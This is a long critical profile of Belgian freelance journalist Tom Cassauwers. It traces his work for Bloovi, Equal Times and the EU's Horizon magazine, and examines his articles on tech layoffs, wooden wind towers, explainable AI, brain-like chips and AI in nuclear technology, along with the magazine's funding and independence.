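# Tom Cassauwers: the career of a Belgian freelance technology journalist

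## His career, education and outlets

Tom Cassauwers is a freelance journalist from Belgium who writes about science, technology and politics. Because he writes for several publications, the record of his career is spread across bylines and short author biographies. It includes Dutch-language headlines on start-ups and Bitcoin, English-language reporting on trade unions in the technology industry, and articles for Horizon, the European Commission's online magazine about EU-funded research.

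### Two author notes

Wind Systems' *Tom Cassauwers*, his author page at an American trade magazine for the wind-energy industry, has the longer list of his outlets. It describes him as a freelance journalist who writes "for outlets such as Trends, BBC, Al Jazeera and Horizon Magazine". The page is the only evidence that he has written for Trends (a Belgian business magazine), the BBC or Al Jazeera, and it gives no article titles or years. Freelancers often write such notes themselves and pick the names that editors will recognise, so the list is a poor guide to where most of his work has appeared.

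After the list of outlets, the note includes a statement that the EU's Horizon programme funded the research "in this article", and that the interviewees' views are not necessarily the Commission's. According to the statement, the funding for Modvion, a Swedish firm that builds wooden wind-turbine towers, came through the European Innovation Council. Somebody seems to have pasted the end of an article into the author's biography, so at least one of his two posts in Wind Systems (2025), a monthly published by Media Solutions in Pelham, Alabama, is probably a reprint of a piece he wrote for Horizon. The magazine may never have commissioned any work from him.

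Social Europe's *Tom Cassauwers* lists different subjects: start-ups, technology, social movements and Latin America. Technology is the only subject on both lists. Neither note is dated, so the difference could mean that his interests changed, or only that he described himself differently to a magazine for engineers and a political site. Neither note mentions his education, and no openly readable professional profile gives it.

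### Start-ups and Bitcoin at Bloovi

His earliest traceable work is probably a group of Dutch articles on Bloovi, a site about business and innovation that often features Belgian companies. Bloovi's *Items met tag "Tom Cassauwers"* lists twelve headlines without bylines, and a tag can mark either an article's subject or its author. But none of the headlines concerns a journalist, and start-ups come first among the subjects in his Social Europe note, so he probably wrote the articles.

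They are harder to date. Half of the headlines mention Bitcoin, cryptocurrency or blockchain, the shared digital ledger on which cryptocurrencies run. One is about whether Bitcoin is a bubble, which would fit the boom of 2017 and the collapse in 2018, but people asked the same question in 2021.

Most of the list looks like journalism about founders and their companies, a staple of business sites. The subjects include a crypto app from Ghent that grew from zero to 300,000 daily users within months, and a Belgian lending platform that lets people borrow from one another without a bank. Other articles cover an 18-year-old who automates FAQ pages with chatbots, and a 22-year-old who raised 25 million dollars in fifteen minutes and is now building "the organisations of the future". Another is about a start-up that emphasises responsible business and refuses to hand out company cars, a common part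 of Belgian salary packages.

Some of the articles report risks and losses. The Belgian Bitcoin association warns of growing fraud and advises people not to use cryptocurrency to get rich quickly. A Dutch start-up wants to make investing in it safer, and a Belgian blockchain project is continuing despite losing more than eight million euros. Several Bloovi headlines quote other people's opinions, which Cassauwers may not share. One is that blockchain will not change the world by itself, and another is that the Chinese government has understood the importance of start-ups very well.

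### Layoffs and unions in the technology industry

By 2023 he was writing in English about the people who work for technology companies. His article *Will tech layoffs silence or galvanise tech workers?* appeared on Social Europe, dated 15 March 2023. Social Europe is a centre-left site for political and economic commentary whose advertisers include the Socialists and Democrats group in the European Parliament. It republished the article from Equal Times, a news site on labour and human rights backed by the International Trade Union Confederation. The two versions differ only in small edits. Elon Musk's public mockery of a disabled Twitter employee happened "this week" in the original and "a week ago" in the reprint, so the original must have come out several days earlier.

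The article opens with employees who are dismissed by email in the middle of the night and, minutes later, can no longer open their inbox or the office door. By then, companies such as Alphabet, Meta and Amazon had laid off more than 120,000 people since the end of 2022. Cassauwers asks how this would affect union organising, which had just begun to gain ground in the industry through groups such as the Tech Workers Coalition. Fear could end it, or well-paid programmers could learn from the layoffs that a high salary does not protect them. Christy Hoffman, general secretary of UNI Global Union, an international federation of unions, takes the second view.

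His main case is Google's office in Zurich, where 250 workers walked out in mid-February 2023 over planned job cuts. They organised the walkout themselves but feared retribution, so the Swiss union syndicom spoke for them, although it had no official presence in the office. Dominik Fitze of syndicom told Cassauwers that some of the staff were Ukrainians and Russians on work visas. If they lost their jobs, the Ukrainians could have to return to a war zone and the Russians could face conscription. The workers had experience from 2018, when Google employees around the world walked out over sexual harassment. They also had time to act, because Swiss law required management to consult an employee council before announcing layoffs, whereas American staff lost their access overnight. The Zurich walkout is good evidence that job cuts can lead workers to organise, but it comes from a single office.

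The article then gives two explanations for why highly profitable companies were cutting jobs. Cassauwers takes the first, a financial one, from reporting by the technology site The Verge. Companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, revenue per worker had fallen, investors wanted smaller workforces, and talk of a recession gave companies a reason to copy each other. The second explanation is that managers wanted to discipline a workforce that had become expensive and restless. Brian Merchant, a technology writer who was about to publish a book on the origins of the rebellion against big tech, argued that the layoffs were partly a response to rising wages and organising. Workers had told Merchant that they could find no logic in the firings, and that some of those who lost their jobs had just been promoted.

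That is weak evidence of motive. Managers who want to frighten people might fire staff seemingly at random, but so might managers who are in a hurry or imitating their competitors. Hoffman attributes the layoffs to imitation in the same article. Cassauwers is careful to write only that management "might" have had discipline in mind. He similarly suggests that the layoffs at Twitter, where Musk had dismissed at least 70 per cent of the staff after buying the company in October 2022, may have served as an example to other firms. Merchant said that some founders and investors did take inspiration from them.

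He quotes two union officials and a critic of the industry, but no company or investor. His own wording is not neutral either, as he writes of "clean brutality" and calls the industry notoriously hostile to organising. Still, he does not predict that the unions will win, and he leaves the question in his headline open. The article covers two of the beats listed in his Social Europe note, technology and social movements.

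### The Horizon byline

For Horizon, unlike Trends, the BBC and Al Jazeera, there is signed work as well as the author note. Science Blog reprinted one of his pieces for the magazine, *At Brussels' EU science fair, children sketch new inventions*, and kept the byline "By Tom Cassauwers". The article reports from Science is Wonderful!, an EU fair in Brussels where researchers try to interest children in their work with superheroes, soap bubbles and dance music. It opens in a lecture hall, with a class of 11-year-olds and "I Like to Move It" playing at full volume.

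## Writing for Horizon, the EU's research magazine

The EU funds research through a multi-year framework programme, called Horizon 2020 until 2020 and Horizon Europe since 2021. The same programme also funds Horizon magazine, which has covered European science since 2013. The Commission's Directorate-General for Research and Innovation is in charge of the magazine. The Commission therefore pays for both Cassauwers's articles in Horizon and the research they describe.

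### The budget and the publisher

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 19.12.2022 adopting a financing decision for 2023-2024* (2022) allowed 1.52 million euros a year for the magazine and the department's other publications, such as brochures and reports. It also included plans for a new four-year contract for the magazine, worth up to 5 million euros, or 1.25 million a year. *Commission Implementing Decision of 29.11.2024 on the financing for 2025-2026* (2024) raised the shared budget to 2.5 million euros a year. Neither decision gives the cost of the magazine alone.

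Both decisions classify the magazine as communication. They describe it as a flagship that features the priorities and achievements of EU-funded research, for readers who include people interested in "engaging and journalistic content". In 2022, the general aim of the communication budget was to publicise that results had come about with EU support, which a correct credit line would achieve. By 2024, the aim was to publicise that EU funding had a "tangible positive impact on people's lives", which is harder to do in a story about a failed project.

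It is less clear who produces the magazine. A description from 2024 or earlier names the communications agency ICF Next as publisher on behalf of the Directorate-General. The magazine's current About page has almost the same sentence without the agency's name. The Directorate-General manages the website, according to an accessibility statement that the magazine reviewed in April 2026, and questions to the editor go to a Commission email address. But the 2024 decision lists editorial production among the services that the Commission needs to buy, so an outside contractor, possibly still ICF Next, probably does much of the work.

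### From grant to article

According to Horizon Magazine's republication rules, its stories focus on "EU-funded scientists and projects", which can be on almost any subject. In early December 2026, the European Commission's front page for the magazine carried stories on building materials made from mushroom roots, the navigation of dung beetles and a trial of radiotherapy for brain cancer that has returned. It also advertised a campaign about how the EU "stands for science".

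A journalist then interviews the researchers and writes the story for a general audience. The older description called the writers "independent science journalists", as does Robohub's *Horizon Magazine*, a profile on a robotics site that republishes other outlets' work. The current About page calls them only "science journalists", but the change probably means little, because the republication rules still describe them as "established, independent journalists". Cassauwers is independent in the sense that he is a freelancer with other clients.

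The magazine's public pages don't cover two things that matter for its independence: who picks the projects, and whether the researchers and Commission staff can read an article and ask for changes before it appears. They also don't list the writers' fees.

Horizon articles end with a disclosure. In 2020, the one under Cassauwers's article on explainable AI was a single statement that the EU had funded the research. By 2024, the magazine had added that the interviewees' views are not necessarily the Commission's. This standard wording also appears under a Horizon story on Science Blog about a headset that can transfer smells.

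The disclosure covers funding for the research but omits that the Commission also paid for the journalism. Readers have to infer this from the magazine's full title, "the EU Research and Innovation Magazine", or look it up.

### A wooden tower in Sweden

The disclosure in his Wind Systems biography comes from *Rethinking wind power's towers and turbines* (Cassauwers, 2024), an article about new wind turbine designs. It begins in the Swedish municipality of Skara, where a turbine on a 105-metre wooden tower began operating in February 2024. The tower was the first commercial installation by Modvion, whose EU-funded project had run from October 2020 to September 2023.

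One argument for wood is that it makes tall towers easier to transport. Manufacturers normally build towers by stacking steel cylinders. A taller tower needs a broader base, so above a certain height the bottom cylinder becomes too large and heavy to move by road. Modvion instead makes C-shaped panels of laminated wood and glues them together into a cylinder. Otto Lundman, the company's chief executive, told Cassauwers that a steel tower in similar pieces would need bolts, which would make it much more expensive.

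Modvion says its wood is 55 per cent stronger than steel of the same weight. According to the article, a wooden tower is a third lighter than a comparable steel one, and Lundman said making it produces 90 per cent less emissions. He wanted a larger factory by 2027 and a tenth of the world market within a decade.

The second half is about XROTOR, an EU-funded project led by William Leithead and James Carroll of the University of Strathclyde in Scotland. Conventional turbines leave a wake of disturbed wind, so they have to stand far apart. Turbines that rotate around their tower can stand closer together, but their blades turn slowly, and they need larger and more expensive machinery to produce the same energy. XROTOR's design has a large X-shaped rotor that turns around the tower, with small conventional rotors at its tips. The small rotors spin very fast and generate the electricity. Leithead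 expected the design to cut costs by 20 per cent compared with conventional turbines of similar size, but the team had only tested the idea in simulations. He thought it would take at least four more years to reach the real world.

The disclosure under the article has the same wording as the one on his author page, which also mentions the European Innovation Council, the part of the programme that backs young companies with risky technology. In the magazine's own version, the European Commission's *Rethinking wind power's towers and turbines*, a request to share the article on social media comes directly after the disclosure.

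### Reprints and missing names

Anyone may republish a Horizon article for free, in the original language or in translation, under a Creative Commons licence that requires credit. The magazine asks republishers to keep the journalist's byline, link to the original and name Horizon as the source. A writer may therefore gain only the byline from a reprint.

The Commission has its own reason to want reprints, since both financing decisions list the number of republications and translations on outside platforms in EU member states among the main measures of the magazine's success. A reprint by Engineers Ireland, a professional body, would count toward that number, but one in Wind Systems, an American magazine, would not.

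Other publications republished the wind article. Science Blog carried it on 25 March 2024, with Cassauwers's name at the top and the disclosure at the bottom. Wind Systems ran his *Rethinking Wind Power's Towers and Turbines* (2024) over four pages of its July issue, with American spelling and photographs supplied by Modvion. The editors also put the sentence about XROTOR's end date into the past tense.

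The print version also explains the odd biography on his Wind Systems author page. Wind Systems printed his author note, the funding disclosure and the credit to Horizon in one box headed "About the author". The author page repeats everything in the box except the last sentence, which credits Horizon. His other post there could also be a Horizon reprint.

Engineers Ireland's *How new materials and designs are making wind power's towers and turbines greener and cheaper* credits both him and Horizon but omits the disclosure. Readers can still learn from the text that both projects had EU funding, but they do not see the statement that separates the interviewees' views from the Commission's.

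Republished versions of his Horizon articles sometimes omit his name but keep the magazine's. Tech Xplore, a technology news site, printed his name on the 2020 article about explainable AI. Science Blog ran the same article as *Opening the 'black box' of artificial intelligence* (2020), keeping the funding line but crediting only Horizon. Science Blog also lists "Horizon Magazine" as the author in the page data of the wind article, where readers can identify him only because his name appears in the text.

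Horizon's own republishing tool may be part of the problem. It provides code for copying an article to another site, and in the instructions above the code, Horizon asks for the journalist's byline. But the code for *Rethinking wind power's towers and turbines* contains the headline, the text and the disclosure without the author's name. A republisher who pastes it in unchanged will publish an anonymous article. A search for Cassauwers's byline will therefore probably miss some of his work.

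### How independent are the articles?

Everyone he quotes in the wind article works on one of the two EU-funded projects. Lundman runs Modvion, and Carroll and Leithead led XROTOR. The only other source is WindEurope, an industry association, which supplies a figure for new wind capacity.

Carroll's part in the article is the most awkward. Carroll first appears as an academic with a general view of the industry, arguing that conventional turbines are no longer getting cheaper fast enough and that "more radical improvements" are necessary. The reader learns only in the second half that Carroll was leading a project to develop a radical new turbine. The argument may well be right, but it needed either support from someone outside the project or an earlier mention of Carroll's interest in the project.

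The article does not discuss how a wooden tower copes with fire and decades of damp, which an outside engineer or a maker of steel towers could also have asked about. Cassauwers cites "three notable economic reasons" for optimism about wood (strength, weight and height) but gives no price for a wooden or a steel tower. He also leaves out the size of the EU grant, although Lundman calls the funding "instrumental".

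He is more careful elsewhere. He attributes the strength figure to the company, and he writes in his own voice that XROTOR's benefits "still need to be proven". He also reports that the EU built a record 17 gigawatts of wind power in 2023 but needs 30 a year to meet its 2030 targets, an unflattering comparison for EU policy. But he passes on Modvion's hope of winning a tenth of the world market without comment, though its first commercial tower had been running for only about a month.

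The interviews in the article on explainable AI follow the same pattern, with all three people he quotes holding posts in EU-funded projects on the subject. He also links to outside evidence, including American newspaper reporting and a scientific study that cast doubt on software used in sentencing. But this criticism is aimed at the kind of system that the EU projects hope to improve on, so it strengthens the case for funding them. Nobody in the article questions whether the projects' approach will work. His report from the science fair in Brussels is even closer to the funder, because the fair is an EU event.

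The safeguards do not really address this. As a freelancer he can turn down an assignment and write for other outlets, which a Commission press officer cannot do. But he depends on editors for his next assignment, and being freelance gives him no control over which projects the magazine covers. The disclosure that the researchers had EU money helps readers discount the enthusiasm. The statement about the interviewees' views mainly protects the Commission from being held to what they said. The magazine's legal notice offers similar protection by attributing the information and views in the articles to their authors.

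Still, nothing in the wind article suggests that the Commission dictated its contents. It quotes no Commission official, and a writer with complete freedom could have written much the same text if assigned to explain two EU-funded projects in a few pages. Research magazines often assign articles like this, including those that universities publish about their own scientists. The article explains what the researchers are building and why, but readers would need another source to judge whether wooden towers are a good investment.

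His article on technology layoffs for the union-backed Equal Times was just as one-sided in its choice of interviewees, this time in the unions' favour. A handful of articles is limited evidence, but the outlet and the assignment seem more likely to explain whom he quotes than any loyalty to the Commission.

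## How artificial intelligence became a recurring subject

Cassauwers has written about artificial intelligence since at least April 2019. He has four dated articles on the subject: one on fake news in 2019, one on explainable AI in 2020, and two from June 2025, on computer chips and on nuclear technology. He wrote all four for Horizon, so he interviewed mostly researchers with EU grants. No article of his on AI is known from the four and a half years between the second and third, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT. AI is a recurring subject in his Horizon work, but four articles in six years are weak evidence that he specializes in it.

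The dates of the four Horizon articles come from reprints on Science Blog, so some of the originals may have appeared a little earlier. Cassauwers may have written others, since some reprints omit his name. The undated chatbot article on Bloovi seems to be mainly a profile of a young founder. No known article of his on AI appeared in the Flemish newspaper De Standaard or the Belgian magazine MO*, or in any outlet in 2026.

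### Fake news in 2019

*Can artificial intelligence help end fake news?* (Cassauwers, 2019) starts with an online program that can put a sentence into Barack Obama's voice. Cassauwers writes that people can now "easily and accurately make anyone say anything", which overstated what the tools of 2019 could do but is mostly true today. He takes the phrase "arms race" from a 2017 article in Nature about Hany Farid, a computer scientist then at Dartmouth College who detects manipulated videos. He interviewed two other researchers, who were trying to detect fake news in very different ways.

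Francesco Nucci of Engineering Group, an Italian technology company, was the principal researcher on Fandango, a set of tools for journalists. One tool looks for signs that somebody has altered an image or video. Another takes stories that fact-checkers have found to be false and searches for pages and posts with similar wording, so that journalists can trace them to a common origin. A third brings together open data from across Europe. If a story claims that immigrants commit most of a country's crimes, a journalist can use it to find the national figures quickly. The Belgian broadcaster VRT, the Italian news agency ANSA and the Spanish non-profit Civio were testing the software.

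Michael Bronstein, a professor at the University of Lugano and Imperial College London, led GoodNews, which assessed news stories by how they spread rather than by their content. Software that analyses text has trouble with different languages and with false claims in images, and it has no access to encrypted messages on WhatsApp. Sharing patterns depend less on language. For example, a false story on Facebook might have far more shares than likes, while ordinary posts tend to have more likes. Bronstein's team trained its model on Twitter data about stories that journalists had fact-checked, and used such patterns to give each news item a credibility score.

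Cassauwers gives no accuracy figure for either project, though Bronstein's team had published one in February 2019. Given one false story and one true one, its model ranked them correctly about 93 per cent of the time. That is good for a prototype, but if most stories on a platform are true, a model with that error rate could still flag many true ones. Cassauwers doesn't discuss what would happen to those stories.

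Neither researcher thought technology could end fake news. Nucci called the issue a philosophical question about how people deal with the truth, and Bronstein said it would be naive to expect technology to repair a loss of trust in the media and institutions. Cassauwers reports both views without answering the headline's question himself.

Bronstein's team hoped to sell its service to customers such as Facebook and Twitter through a start-up, Fabula AI. Twitter bought the company that June. Horizon covered the subject again, probably in 2026, with the European Commission's *An arms race over disinformation*, which is not among Cassauwers's known articles. The newer projects divide the work similarly. AI4Media detected manipulated content, again with VRT as a tester, while AI4Trust followed how false stories spread. Image generators had improved so fast that the AI4Media researchers had to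 keep retraining their detectors.

### The Loomis case

"Opening the 'black box' of artificial intelligence", which Horizon published on 1 December 2020, is the longest of the four articles. Cassauwers asks how people can rely on or challenge an AI system when they cannot see how it reached its result. Such a system is called a "black box".

Cassauwers uses the example of Eric Loomis, whom police arrested in La Crosse, Wisconsin, in February 2013 in a car that had been involved in a shooting. A judge sentenced Loomis to six years in prison after consulting COMPAS, commercial software that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. He leaves out that Loomis denied taking part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing the police and driving a car without its owner's consent.

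He also confuses two courts' decisions. According to the article, Loomis complained to the US Supreme Court in 2017, and the court rejected the case because the sentence would have been the same without the algorithm. The Wisconsin Supreme Court gave that reason when it ruled against Loomis in July 2016. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017 without giving a reason, so it never decided whether judges may use software whose workings are secret. In the copy on Science Blog, Cassauwers's hyperlink for the rejection goes to an article in The Atlantic rather than to either court's decision, which may explain the mistake.

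The Wisconsin ruling would have helped his argument. The judges allowed courts to consult COMPAS, but not to use its scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. They also required a written warning that the software's maker does not disclose how it calculates the scores, and that some studies had raised questions about the software's treatment of minority defendants. In Wisconsin, Loomis objected to the use of gender. The petition to the US Supreme Court added race, which Cassauwers also mentions.

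Cassauwers links to a single study to support his statement that "a number of revelations" had cast doubt on COMPAS. The study, from 2018, was by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, whose phrase "arms race" Cassauwers had quoted a year earlier. Dressel and Farid found that COMPAS was right about 65 per cent of the time, roughly as often as untrained people recruited online. A simple formula using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions did equally well.

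COMPAS is an awkward example for an article about explainable AI. Its maker could publish the method but keeps it as a trade secret, whereas the other systems in the article are hard to understand even with all the code. Cassauwers treats secrecy and complexity as one problem, though a disclosure rule would be enough to fix the first and would barely help with the second.

He also calls a Dutch service that closed in 2018 an "AI sentencing system". The service, e-Court, offered private arbitration in matters such as unpaid bills. It did not sentence anyone, as his own description of its cases makes fairly clear.

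### Two ways to explain a decision

Fosca Giannotti of Italy's National Research Council led XAI, a project on systems that help people make decisions, such as software that suggests diagnoses to doctors or advises banks on loans. In one of the article's examples, a program learns from photographs of skin and then estimates whether a new patient has skin cancer. Programs like this often use deep learning, which passes data through dozens or hundreds of layers of small calculations. Giannotti said that sometimes even the designer cannot follow the program's logic.

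One option is to leave the black box as it is and attach a second program, which Giannotti called an "explanator". It sends many inputs to the black box and uses the results to reconstruct how the system works. For a loan system, it might vary only an applicant's income and record when the answer changes. The reconstruction is a guess from outside, so it can match the black box on every case tried and still be wrong about the reasons.

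The other option is a "white box", a model designed so that people can understand it. Cassauwers writes that these are often less powerful, and that very large datasets, such as collections of high-resolution images, often require a black box. Giannotti would not say which approach was better, because it depends on the data. The COMPAS study Cassauwers linked is a good argument for white boxes in at least one field, since a formula with two inputs matched the commercial product, but he doesn't make that connection.

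An explanation can also be a counterfactual, which describes what would have had to be different for the result to change. Suppose a bank's system turns down a loan applicant. The counterfactual is the nearest case in which the system would have approved the loan, here one where the applicant earns €1,000 more a year. The applicant learns something useful without having to understand the model, and the bank does not have to reveal it. But there is usually more than one such case. The system might also have approved a smaller loan, and whoever designs the explanation decides which alternative the applicant hears about.

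Senén Barro of the University of Santiago de Compostela was scientific coordinator of NL4XAI, which trained researchers in explainable AI. Barro wanted systems to explain themselves in ordinary language, perhaps through a chatbot. He said the biggest challenge was finding ways to test whether an explanation is good. His colleague José María Alonso said people's judgements of an explanation depend on their background. A programmer looking for an error and a doctor deciding on a treatment need to know different things.

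This problem matters more for a chatbot than Cassauwers suggests. A fluent explanation can persuade users whether or not it describes what the system did, so asking them whether it is clear would be a poor test.

The EU has continued to fund work on these questions. HaDEA, the agency that manages part of the EU's research funding, describes six current projects in *EU-funded projects addressing the challenges of trustworthy AI* (2026). AIXPERT is building a platform meant to make many types of AI model explainable, with planned uses in healthcare, recruitment and other fields. FAITH is developing a way to assess how trustworthy a system is, and will test it in seven fields. EXTRA-BRAIN is closer to the white-box approach because it aims to replace conventional deep networks with more explainable ones inspired by the brain. As the funder, HaDEA describes what the projects intend to do but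 gives no results.

### Is there a right to an explanation?

Cassauwers writes as a plain fact that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, "even includes a right to explainability for consumers". In 2020 legal scholars disagreed about that. The law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. An explanation of an individual decision appears only in the preamble, which is not binding. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that the right did not exist, and Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that it did. (Wachter and Mittelstadt also helped to popularise counterfactual explanations, partly because companies could offer them without opening the black box.)

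The EU's Court of Justice has since mostly supported Cassauwers's view. In February 2025 it ruled on the case of a customer in Austria who had been refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The judges held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach such a result, and that a complex formula is not enough. They suggested that it might be enough to tell a customer how far different personal data would have changed the outcome, which is very close to Giannotti's loan example. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court or data protection authority has to weigh the two interests.

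The right applies to automated decisions, but Giannotti told Cassauwers that humans still make the final decision in the systems XAI studied. However, the court had already decided in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency Schufa, that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, gives people a separate right to an explanation of decisions that seriously affect them and rely on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The right applies even when a human makes the final decision. The person can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems. The right probably would not cover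 the skin cancer program, because the Act generally lists medical devices separately from the systems the right covers.

So Cassauwers's sentence was premature when he wrote it, and is roughly correct now.

### Chips that imitate the brain

He returned to AI in June 2025 to write about what researchers could do with it. In *Brain-like chips are boosting computers and battling cybercrime*, Cassauwers (2025) asks how a smart fridge or an internet-connected toothbrush could detect that hackers are attacking it. Hackers take over such devices and combine them into botnets, networks that they use for larger attacks. A data centre could look for suspicious activity in the traffic of millions of devices, but sending all the data there takes time. The alternative is edge computing, in which the device does the calculations itself, but this requires a fast chip that uses very little electricity.

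The EU-funded project NEUROPULS is designing a chip for AI. Cassauwers interviewed its coordinator, Fabio Pavanello of the French research organisation CNRS, and Matěj Hejda, who works on it at a Hewlett Packard Enterprise laboratory in Belgium. In a conventional computer, data travels constantly between the memory and the processor. AI requires so much data that this connection becomes a bottleneck, which slows the calculations and wastes energy. The team wants to put memory and calculation in the same place, as the brain appears to do. The chip also calculates with light instead of electrical signals. The light moves through microscopic channels, and different colours can carry out separate calculations at the same time.

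Cassauwers's explanation is clear but includes no figures for the chip's speed, energy use or success at detecting attacks, and the team did not expect to finish testing the design until 2027. Even so, he writes that the technology "will provide high bandwidth and low latency" and improve road safety by letting cars react at once. He contrasts this with a car that has to wait for a remote data centre, but self-driving cars already do their urgent calculations on board, so the useful comparison would be with their current chips.

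There is also no discussion of cost. Many household devices are easy to hack because their makers save money on basics such as security updates, and it is hard to see why the same companies would pay for an advanced optical chip. Pavanello did say widespread use was some years away. Hejda saw Nvidia's investment in similar technology as a good sign. It may be, but Hejda's employer also has an interest in the field.

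This is the only one of the four articles with AI's energy use as a main theme. Cassauwers presents it as an engineering problem for small devices and does not discuss data centres' electricity use.

### Nuclear technology and earthquakes

*From protecting patients to predicting disasters* (Cassauwers, 2025) covers three EU-funded projects that combine AI with nuclear technology. The Commission had held an event on the same subject in Brussels on 19 May, about a month before Science Blog reprinted the article.

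The medical project has the most obvious use. Hospitals often base the radiation dose for a scan on the average for a large group, so a slender man may get the same dose as a much heavier one. John Damilakis of the University of Crete led SiNfONiA, which used AI to calculate the lowest dose that would still give a good image of a particular patient. If a woman has had a breast removed, for instance, the model lowers the dose. The project ended in December 2024. Cassauwers does not report how much the model reduced doses or whether any hospital has adopted it.

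El-Peacetolero built a pistol-shaped handheld device to inspect the polymers that protect cables and pipes in nuclear plants. Inspectors normally drill out a sample and send it to a laboratory, which can take weeks. The device shines LED and laser light on the material, and an algorithm compares the reflections with those of known polymers. Alejandro Ribes Cortes of the French energy company EDF said that one extra day of maintenance can cost a plant €1 million. The EU had about 100 working reactors by 2025, fewer than the 126 Cassauwers gives, which was the count before Britain left.

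The part on earthquakes has a much more serious error. Stéphane Labbé of Sorbonne University, who leads the AI work in a project called artEmis, told Cassauwers that existing methods can predict earthquakes "hours to days before they strike". No existing method can do this, and the US Geological Survey states that no scientist has ever predicted a major earthquake. Warning systems detect an earthquake that has already begun, and give people seconds or perhaps a minute before the shaking arrives. Cassauwers reports Labbé's claim without challenging it, which makes the project's goal of one or two months' warning look like an extension of something that works.

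The project plans to measure radon, a radioactive gas, with sensors deep underground and use AI to identify which increases are connected to earthquakes. Cassauwers writes in his own voice that more radon enters the groundwater before an earthquake. For decades, researchers have reported such increases before some earthquakes, but nobody has turned them into a reliable forecast. Radon levels also change with rain and air pressure, and large earthquakes are too rare to give an algorithm many examples to learn from. Cassauwers would probably have learned of these problems if he had called a seismologist outside the project.

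Near the end, Cassauwers briefly discusses the limits of AI. He notes that some methods do not let researchers see why an algorithm made a choice, and calls this a challenge for artEmis. The challenge is bigger than he suggests, because if nobody can tell why a model connected a rise in radon with an earthquake, it is very difficult to distinguish a real warning sign from a coincidence in the data. On bias, Damilakis said that his team shares its code so that others can test it on their own data. This is sensible, since a model trained on one hospital's patients may set the wrong dose for another's.

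This article is about benefits, except for a few sentences on the opacity of AI, which had been the whole subject in 2020.

### His own opinions

Cassauwers is not known to have written an opinion article or given an interview about AI safety, risk or regulation. He comes closest to expressing a view when he introduces a problem. In 2019 he asked readers to imagine elections in which nobody can trust video or audio, and in 2020 he warned that an AI system might reproduce racism without its designers realising it. Both concerns are common, and he does not argue for a particular law or policy in either article.

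Some of the strongest statements in Cassauwers's articles may not be his. The claim that the human brain is more powerful than any computer comes from the summary above the chip article, and editors often write those. The 2020 article ends with a quotation from Giannotti, who predicts that computers will amplify humans rather than replace them.
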